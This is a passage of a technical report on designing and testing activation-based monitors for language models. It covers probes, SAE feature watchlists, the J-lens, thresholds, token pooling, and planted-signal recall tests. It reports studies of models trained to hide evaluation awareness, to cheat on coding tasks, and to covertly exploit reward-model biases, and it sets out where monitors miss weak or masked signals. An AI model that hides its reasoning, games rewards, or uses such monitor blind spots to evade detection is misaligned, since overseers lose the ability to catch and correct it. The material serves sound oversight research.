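With a threshold of 0.75, the second reading detects w whether or not s is present. A linear probe can find this direction from labelled examples in which s varies. The last row shows a remaining risk, which is that the probe may learn a direction that also responds to r if r never appears in the training examples.

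### Choosing features and thresholds

Setting each threshold requires examples with and without the property. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on their artificial activations, they tried 499 thresholds for each feature and kept the one with the best F1 score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for harmless requests. They also tried two thresholds, so that the probe classifies clear cases and a language model classifies those with scores in between. Passing about 8% of cases to the language model reduced errors further, although the error bars were wide.

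False alarms add up over a long watchlist. If 100 features each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts, independently of one another, 63% of harmless texts set off at least one alarm. Keeping that share near 1% requires a rate of 0.01% per feature, and at that rate a builder needs about 100,000 harmless texts to see even ten false alarms from one feature.

Searching a whole dictionary for features to watch also produces chance matches. *VFUSE* (2026), which searches protein models for features related to virulence, tests 12,288 features. At the usual 5% significance level, about 614 of them would pass even if none were related to virulence. The study therefore applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it reports.

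With a TopK SAE, the monitor should read a watched feature before the SAE discards all but the k largest activations. Otherwise, stronger features can still push the watched one out of the top k, which sets it to zero. A JumpReLU SAE doesn't have this problem because each feature has its own cut-off.

### Watching one word with the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also uses the J-lens as a probe for a single word. The paper scores the activation against that word's direction and compares the result with a threshold, without ranking the vocabulary. Gong and colleagues write the score before the softmax as

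score = (JᵀΓᵀu · h) / r(Jh)

Here u is the word's row of the unembedding matrix, Γ is the learned scaling in the model's final normalisation, and r(Jh) is the root-mean-square size of Jh. The direction JᵀΓᵀu is the same for every text, so a builder can compute it once and store it.

The divisor r(Jh) varies from token to token, so it matters for a threshold, though it doesn't change a ranking. Without it, an activation three times as long as another in the same direction scores three times as high. Using the cosine between the activation and the word's direction also removes this difference, and doesn't require computing Jh.

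A threshold on the softmax probability would bring back the competition between features. Suppose two words each have a probability of 10%. If the score of one rises by 5, the probability of the other falls to 0.6%, even though its own score hasn't changed.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to print a section sign in its answer when it recognised a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict this label from earlier activations, using J-lens scores for chosen lists of words about evaluation and deployment. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

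The best of 22 J-lens readouts had a median AUC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, with 0.82 on real user conversations but only 0.52 on the Triggers benchmark. This readout compared words about evaluation with words about deployment, which cancels the softmax's total over the vocabulary. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661. Both medians are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best readout and probe after seeing the scores, and they judged neither method reliable. They had built the lens and the probes on the original model rather than the retrained one, which made the task harder. Even so, the result shows that a sensible list of words can miss much of what a builder wants to detect.

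### A monitor for seven topics

The rule for choosing features can matter as much as the detector that uses them. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) compared several rules for choosing features in a monitor that labels the topic of every token as a model generates text. They used Gemma 3 1B and 4B with public JumpReLU SAEs for the last ten layers of each model.

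Their data were 10,000 artificial conversations, each with one question and one answer, which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote and checked. The conversations covered seven business topics, such as law, healthcare and customer service, with an average of 2.65 topics each. The researchers trained on 7,000 conversations and tested on 1,500. They used three types of detector, all of which see only the current and earlier tokens:

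- A GRU keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token.
- A ConvNeXt-style network reads a window of the last 379 tokens.
- A small transformer can look back at every earlier token.

Each layer's SAE had 16,384 features, and the monitor kept up to 150 of them. The researchers chose these in three ways:

- *Summation* keeps the features with the largest total activation over the training tokens. It ignores the topic labels.
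- The *F-statistic* keeps the features whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to how much it varies within a topic.
- *Group lasso* trains a linear probe to predict the topics from all the features, with a penalty that removes most of them from the probe entirely.

Summation can select features that don't distinguish the topics over features that do. Suppose one feature has an activation of about 20 on every token, and another has an activation of 10 on legal text and zero elsewhere. If a seventh of the tokens are legal, the second feature averages only 1.4, so summation ranks it below the first. The F-statistic ranks the second feature higher, and it doesn't change when a feature's activations are multiplied by a constant.

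Summation also favours layers with large activations. It selects each layer's largest features, up to 150 per layer, so the layers with the largest activations supply the largest inputs to the detector. Mallagundla and Patel warn that these layers then receive a large share of the attribution whether or not the detector depends on them. To measure dependence more directly, they set each layer's features to zero in turn and retested the detector.

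The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. The loss is in percentage points of intersection over union, which compares the tokens a detector assigns to a topic with those that belong to it. The study calls this measure "overlap", but it is unrelated to overlapping directions. "Strongest per token" means the monitor chose each layer's 150 most active features separately at every token, and "no SAE" means the detector used the full activations.

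| Input | F1, GRU | F1, ConvNeXt | F1, transformer | Loss without the most important layer, GRU | Same, ConvNeXt | Same, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 32.5 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Group lasso | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Strongest per token | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| No SAE | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

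In the most extreme case, the GRU with summed features lost 32.5 points when layer 29 was zeroed, but with the F-statistic it lost only 1.2 points when its most important layer was zeroed. The order was reversed for the ConvNeXt detector on Gemma 3 1B, which lost 2.7 points with summation and 7.1 with the F-statistic.

The rules also differed in accuracy. On the 4B model, the F-statistic raised F1 by 9.0 points for the GRU and by about 3 for the other two detectors. On the 1B model, the gain was at most 1.9 points, and the ConvNeXt detector gained nothing. The gap widened when the detectors labelled answers Gemma had written. On the 4B model, the GRU with summed features assigned 69% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about, compared with 95% under the F-statistic. These answers had no token-by-token labels, so the study doesn't show whether the detectors detected changes of topic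 in the right place.

Choosing the strongest features at each token worked well, and with the ConvNeXt detector it was more accurate than any fixed selection. A magnitude ranking can therefore work well in a monitor when the list is long and the property is strongly represented, as topics probably are. The study provides little evidence about weak features, and it used one set of artificial conversations and one random seed.

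Monitoring a fixed selection of features takes far fewer parameters. On the 4B model, the ten complete SAEs have 839 million parameters, but the monitor needs only the 3.84 million encoder parameters that compute the chosen features. The detectors had at most 3.6 million parameters with a fixed selection, compared with 14.9 to 42.5 million when the features changed from token to token.

Scale matters most when few features are watched. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, chose 1,024 SAE features by the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples. They note that this can favour a large feature that separates the groups poorly over a small one that separates them well. They report that in earlier tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, correcting for scale helped when fewer than 32 features were selected,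 but larger selections did well without it.

### SAE features or whole activations

A probe on the whole activation can detect a property that has no SAE feature, such as most of the repeated names in GPT-2. Monitoring an SAE feature takes fewer labelled examples than a probe, because the feature's direction already exists and the builder only has to find it and set a threshold.

Comparisons published in 2025 gave conflicting results on whether SAE features or whole activations are more accurate. According to Mallagundla and Patel's summary, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAE features when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Smith and colleagues found SAE probes worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of text. However, Gallifant and colleagues found SAE features better than whole activations for safety classification, and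 SAE probes worked well in a system that detected personal data for Rakuten.

Newer results mostly favour whole activations or show a tie. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, linear probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had plenty of data and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, so the result may not apply to rare ones. In the topic study, the GRU and the transformer did equally well with features selected by F-statistic and with whole activations, while the ConvNeXt detector scored two points higher with whole activations.

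*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared single SAE features with single coordinates from a singular value decomposition, which involves no sparse training. The coordinates detected labels better in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18 in AUC. But these settings came from only nine pairs of model and task, and the two methods chose from different numbers of candidates. In *VFUSE*, SAE features gave the best result. At one block of a protein model, they beat whole activations by 0.054 in AUC when related proteins were kept out of the test set, but the study found no consistent advantage elsewhere.

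To build a probe for a rare behaviour, a builder can start with a few verified cases and a large collection of ordinary text. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one to ten positive examples to train probes for spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than matching the number of positive ones, raised the AUC of their five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding artificial examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real positive ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

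### Combining scores over tokens

A probe gives a score for every token, but monitoring often requires one decision for a whole text. Averaging the scores dilutes a signal that lasts only a few tokens. Taking the maximum score preserves the signal, but makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer.

Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a forbidden request adds 5 to the scores of ten tokens. The table shows what happens as the text gets longer. The threshold for the mean allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary texts, and the threshold for the maximum is fixed at 4.

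| Length of text | Requests detected by the mean | False alarms from the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | over 99% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 23% | 3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 3% | 27% |

The maximum detects nearly every request at all three lengths. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also make it miss weaker signals.

Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum combines the advantages of both. In the example, averaging ten tokens reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.32, while a window that covers the request still averages about 5. A threshold of 2 would detect almost every request with practically no false alarms, even in 10,000 tokens. Real scores are harder to separate this way, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and extreme values are more common than in this example.

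Kramár and colleagues tested several such rules for Gemini, Google's language model. One is a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, so a single token with a score of 8 raises it from 0 to 4, and three in a row raise it to 7. Another takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights. A third, MultiMax, adds the maxima of several learned scores. In their tests, MultiMax handled long texts better than probes that average over all tokens. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long texts.

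The last token alone is sometimes enough, because a language model can gather information from the whole text at that position. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUC over 20 domains of 0.952 for the last token, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. Averaging only over the response raised the mean's AUC to 0.932, so most of its disadvantage came from tokens outside the response. All these texts had at most 512 tokens.

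The maximum did better in other studies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, found that the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got its best results from the last token for text about the environment, and from the maximum for text about social issues and corporate governance. A builder should choose the rule by testing on texts of the same length and kind as those the monitor will be used on.

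### Unnamed properties and misleading probes

A watchlist can't report a property that isn't on it. Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk between the topics of their test answers. Their detectors had no category for this text and mostly labelled it "General news & content". For one detector, precision on that topic fell from 84% to 61%. Detectors with separate thresholds could have left the jokes and small talk unlabelled, but that text would still have gone unreported. Showing a short ranked list next to the watchlist gives unexpected features some chance of being seen.

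A probe can also learn a property that merely accompanies the intended one. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, studied a skin-cancer classifier trained without any images that showed the outline of a microscope lens. They added this outline to test images and made it increasingly common in those of melanoma. As the correlation between the outline and melanoma grew, linear probes attributed up to 12% of the total importance in the classifier's last layers to the outline, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. The researchers' own method, which divides a layer's variance among all the candidate properties at once, attributed less than 1% to the outline.

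The builder can reduce this problem by choosing examples that have only one of the two properties. To detect dishonesty instead of ignorance, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when it was under no pressure to lie. Donnelly and colleagues found that the first word of the prompt predicted the section sign in one of their benchmarks with an AUC of 0.973, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a probe detects awareness of being tested.

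Even a probe that reads the right property may rely on features with little effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to be deceptive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between the two answers was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

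They then ablated sets of 16 features and measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's score moved, relative to its original value.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by direction and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
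| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The first removal took away 13.9% of the activation's length and the second only 5.7%, so size doesn't explain why the first changed fewer answers.

Projecting out the probe's direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. The feature set that came closest to this effect was selected by both activation and direction, and it also moved the probe's score the most. So activation helps in judging a feature's importance once the builder has chosen a direction to watch. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

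For an alarm to work, the watched feature only has to correlate with the behaviour in the texts the monitor reads. Suppressing the feature to prevent the behaviour works only if the feature has a causal effect on it, and suppression may not have the intended effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

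## Measuring how often a monitor misses a weak signal

A monitor's report does not show which features the monitor missed, so a tester can count misses only in cases where the feature is known in advance to be present. The usual measure is recall at k, the share of those cases in which the feature appears in the top-k list. A tester can create such cases by adding the feature to stored activations.

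### A planted-signal test

The design recommended below measures recall at different signal strengths and how much of the lost recall is due to a strong feature. Researchers have published versions of its steps, but apparently nobody has run the whole test.

1. *Choose the features.* Pick at least 60 features that the monitor should catch, and estimate each one's direction from labelled text.
2. *Record a background.* Run the model on ordinary texts without these features and store the activations at the layer the monitor reads.
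3. *Plant each feature at graded strengths.* Add its direction to the stored activations at strengths from zero up to that of a typical strong feature, and note whether it makes the list.
4. *Repeat with competition.* Add a strong, overlapping feature to the same activations and run the monitor again. Then replace it with a group of strong features that often co-occur with the planted one but don't overlap with it.
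5. *Plot the curves.* For each condition, plot recall at k against the planted feature's strength divided by the strong feature's. The gap between the curve without competition and either of the others measures masking.

Suppose a feature needs a score of 3 to appear on the monitor's list, and interference from the rest of the text makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The tester plants the weak feature w alone, then with a strong feature s at strength 10, then with a group of co-occurring features that raises the required score to 6.

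| Strength of w | Ratio to s | Recall, w alone | Recall, with s | Recall, with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 84% | 0% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 99.9% | 2% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

When w is alone, it reaches 50% recall at strength 3. It needs strength 8 when s is present, because their overlap lowers w's score by 5, and strength 6 when the group is present. Joint decomposition should remove most of the increase seen with s, but not the increase seen with the group.

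The row for strength zero gives the false-alarm rate. If the tester plants r instead of w, s alone gives r a score of 6, so r makes the list 99.9% of the time at strength zero. Recall for r would look almost perfect at every strength, even though the monitor lists r about as often when it is absent.

Planting a feature at the monitor's own layer doesn't require running the network again, and any miss is caused by the monitor. Planting it a few layers earlier also tests whether the network carries the feature forward, but then a miss may mean the layers in between removed it.

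### Published versions of the steps

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures recall on features that a task requires. The researchers wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute an intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word. They chose one token per prompt to represent the concept and counted the concept as recovered if that token ranked in the top k at any layer. On all six sets, the J-lens recovered more concepts across a range of k than the logit lens or the tuned lens, a readout trained to predict the model's final output from each layer.

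These signals are natural, but the tester can't set their strength, and every concept was a single-token word. In another test on 126 prompts with concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens's top-ten recall fell sharply as the number of tokens increased. Recall on single-token words therefore overstates how many concepts the J-lens finds in general.

A miss on such prompts can also mean that the model never computed the concept. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the J-lens in a section of the commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and colleagues. His team repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B with new prompts. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. A tester can exclude some cases where the model never computed the concept by keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly.

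The closest precedent for testing graded strengths is the planted-thought experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues injected 100 concepts at a range of strengths. They plotted the median reciprocal rank, where a concept scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.04 if 25th. The experiment tested whether the model could report the concept, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor misses one. A median can also hide misses. If 60 concepts rank first and 40 never appear, the median is 1 but the recall is 60%.

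A second experiment did measure a monitor's score. The researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, using a direction they had not derived from the J-lens. Their score was the average J-lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. The score rose with steering strength on all six sets of tasks. They used only three strengths and reported averages, which don't show how many individual texts would have set off an alarm.

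Natural features may not occur at every strength. Gurnee and colleagues also blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the proportions, but from about 38% of the depth onwards it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. If other features behave this way, the middle of the recall curve matters less than its ends. To turn a curve into a miss rate, the tester should weight each strength by how often it occurs in real text. In the example, if w always appears with s, half the time at strength 6 and half at 8, recall is 26% and the miss rate is 74%.

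There is the least evidence on the effect of competition. In one experiment, the model copied a sentence while concentrating on a topic, such as citrus fruits, and working out 3² − 2 in its head. The answer to the sum reached the top five J-lens words somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the sum was the only mental task, and in 72% when the model also had a topic to think about. The experiment compared trials with and without competition, but only at a single, unknown signal strength. The model may also have solved fewer of the sums when it had a topic to think about, so masking may not explain the whole 23-point drop.

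### Models trained to misbehave

Some researchers train a model to misbehave and then check whether a monitor detects the misbehavior. They know what to look for, but the training determines how strong the signal is.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a clean baseline model and to three later versions from successive stages of training, first on documents about cheating in coding tasks, then on the coding tasks themselves, and then on safe behaviour. For 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" reached the lens's top ten. When they forced the answer to begin with "I" and read the lens at that token, the three later versions showed many such words and the baseline almost none. The signal was weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own answer, and no version showed it on prompts that weren't about coding.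 A recall figure therefore applies only to the positions and kinds of text tested.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens words even on requests such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a baseline model, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the misaligned model. Most of the top words in the examples were ordinary descriptions of the model, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", so a much shorter list might have left out "reward" and "bias".

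In both audits the researchers knew which words to count. Nanda suspects that the first kind of misalignment is easy to detect, because a single prominent direction probably represents it. The second result impressed him more, but he warns that narrow training can keep the trained topic present in a model's activations all the time. Misbehaviour that develops without such training may leave a weaker signal.

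### Synthetic data and controls

Synthetic activations let the tester control every feature's strength, overlap and co-occurrence, so the whole design is easiest to run on them. The tester can also use them to check directly whether measures such as explained variance reflect an SAE's quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting, so the task was possible.

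Averages over features can also mislead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair SAE entries with true features and average the cosines of the pairs. An average of 0.9 could mean that every direction is slightly off, or that 90% are perfect and the rest are missing. Reporting recall for each feature, sorted by strength, would distinguish the two cases.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used synthetic data to test the benchmarks themselves. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations and checked whether three common benchmarks gave higher scores to the SAEs that matched those features better. He added several controls that a monitor's tester can copy:

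- A perfect SAE, built from the true features, should get the best score.
- SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder should do badly.
- Features outside the SAE's dictionary should be hard to detect.

Two benchmarks failed the audit. Targeted probe perturbation removes SAE entries and measures whether this damages the probe for one class more than the probes for others. Spurious correlation removal measures how much removing entries corrects a deliberately biased probe. With 500 entries removed, both scores fell as SAEs were trained longer on real language-model activations. A tester should likewise damage the monitor and confirm that its recall score gets worse.

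Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 entries removed, the mean score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021, so scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On the most reliable benchmark, which trains small probes on 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough. Testing many features and repeating the test with new seeds is therefore worth the extra computation.

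### What planted signals leave out

A planted direction may match what the monitor reads more closely than a natural feature does. If the tester plants a word's J-lens direction and the monitor reads the same direction, all of the planted strength counts towards the score. But the J-lens part of a natural concept vector has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so a test that plants the J-lens direction at strength 10 would greatly overstate recall for a natural concept of length 10. Planting the average difference in activations between real texts with and without the feature is more realistic.

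Even that difference is a single fixed vector. A natural feature can vary in direction from text to text, change other features along with it, and combine several features. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as "capital L or lowercase l", and he included such combinations in his synthetic tasks. A tester who plants only the capital-letter direction would not find out that the monitor misses the lowercase one.

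The tester also has to know a feature before planting it, and features people can name and label are probably easier to detect. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the features in its dictionary and none of the others, and the dictionary covers a quarter of all features, as in Chanin's experiment. Testing only features in the dictionary would give a recall of 90%, but recall over all features would be 22.5%.

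### Checks that need no labels

Some checks work without a known feature. The most direct one is to remove everything below the cut-off at once:

1. Encode an activation and keep its k largest features.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other active features, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes.
4. Compare this with the effect of subtracting random vectors of the same length.

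If the output changes much more than it does with random vectors, the list omits features that matter together, even if none matters alone. The check doesn't identify them, and it can miss features that affect only later replies.

Another test is to remove the features a monitor lists and measure how well the model performs without them. When Gurnee and colleagues projected out the top ten J-lens directions at every position, the model did almost as well as before on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but not on complex reasoning. A ten-word J-lens list therefore leaves out most of what the model needs for the first two tasks.

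A tester can also check whether the list is stable. The same researchers switched off 1% of the attention heads and counted how many of the original top 25 words remained. They call this "recall@25", although it measures agreement between two lists, not detection of known features. At the most affected layers, 67% of the words remained after they switched off the heads that spread J-lens content between tokens. After they switched off random heads, 86% remained, and the model's top prediction changed at only 2% of positions. Part of the list can therefore change with little effect on the model's top prediction.

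Comparing two monitors gives a rough estimate of how many events both miss. If one finds 40 events, the other finds 50, and 20 are in both sets, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. Together they found 70, so they missed about 30. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the monitors miss events independently, and the estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same weak features. Nanda expects readouts of the J-lens and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embeddings.

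### How many trials are enough

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. For 60 trials it is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

A monitor with no misses in 60 trials may therefore still miss about one case in 20. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Highest compatible miss rate |
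|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. These limits apply to each point on a curve separately, so testing five strengths under three conditions takes 900 trials, 60 per point. Near 50% recall, 60 trials give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Using the same background activations in every condition makes the estimated gap between curves more precise, because differences between texts affect all the curves alike.

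The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Planting one feature in 60 texts gives little evidence about other features, and trials at 60 positions in one conversation may all succeed or fail together. A tester who wants to generalise to new features should count each feature as one trial, even if it was planted in many texts.

### False alarms in longer lists

Recall never falls as k grows, and it reaches 100% when the list includes every candidate, so the tester also has to report false alarms. If six relevant features are present and all six are on the list, a ten-entry list has four false alarms and a fifty-entry list has 44.

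For a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a watched word enters the list, a simple model gives the expected number of chance alarms. If every word in a vocabulary of N is equally likely to appear, and the monitor watches W words in R lists of length k, the number is

W × k × R / N

The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens, with the monitor reading 14 layers at each token.

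| k | Chance alarms, 20 words watched | Chance alarms, 100 words watched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 140 |
| 25 | 70 | 350 |
| 50 | 140 | 700 |

Real lists aren't random, and an ordinary text about fraud would produce many more alarms for "fraud". A clean baseline on short prompts is also weak evidence. If the monitor reads one token per prompt, with k = 10 and 20 watched words, the expected number of chance alarms is only 0.028 per prompt, so 40 prompts would produce about one.

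The problem is worse when the event is rare. Gurnee and colleagues compared their J-lens score for test awareness with labels from a natural-language autoencoder on transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. On those and a sample of the rest, the J-lens score had an AUC of 0.853. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 40 of the 198 and raise about 940 false alarms. A threshold with a 10% rate would catch about 115 and raise about 9,400. Some of these false alarms may be real cases that the autoencoder missed.

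Requiring a word to appear in several layers or at neighbouring tokens removes some false alarms caused by chance. The instructions for an automated auditor in the J-lens study recommend this rule. But the rule also removes weak signals that appear only once, so the tester should measure recall again after adding it.

### Claims about coverage

The auditor was a language model that could request the top 25 J-lens words at any token, from one layer. It had to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. Another model scored its answers out of ten, half for correctness and half for evidence. In four of the six cases, the auditor did about as well as one with a natural-language autoencoder. It did worse on a case of reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and on one where Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian (6.0 against 9.9).

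In the second case, one claim was that the model already represented the user as Russian before the first cultural clue, the word "vodka". The J-lens list, which covered 25 words at one layer, contained no Russian-specific words there, and the auditor took this to mean that the model had no such representation. It isn't certain that this was a miss, though, because the answer key came from findings made with the autoencoder, which gave that method an advantage.

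Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts for review because it takes little compute and people can read its output directly. They don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring. Well-practised computations can bypass the representations it reads, so a misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced enough might bypass them too. A plan whose central idea has no single-token name may also not show up clearly. They add that some of its output lists make no sense to a human reader, and they don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

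Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives, through errors in the method or in how people interpret it. He expects misses because some concepts don't correspond to tokens, and because a concept that only one part of the network writes and only one other part reads may not use the shared direction. He expects false positives because averaging Jacobians over ordinary text gives noisy directions. He says basically no existing interpretability method reliably flags everything important.

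Nanda still wants to use the J-lens on Gemini, mainly to generate hypotheses. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without saying why, and the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. Nanda writes that he would not have thought to explain this by a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. He would treat such a finding as some evidence and check it with other methods, and he would like more data on how often the J-lens is wrong.
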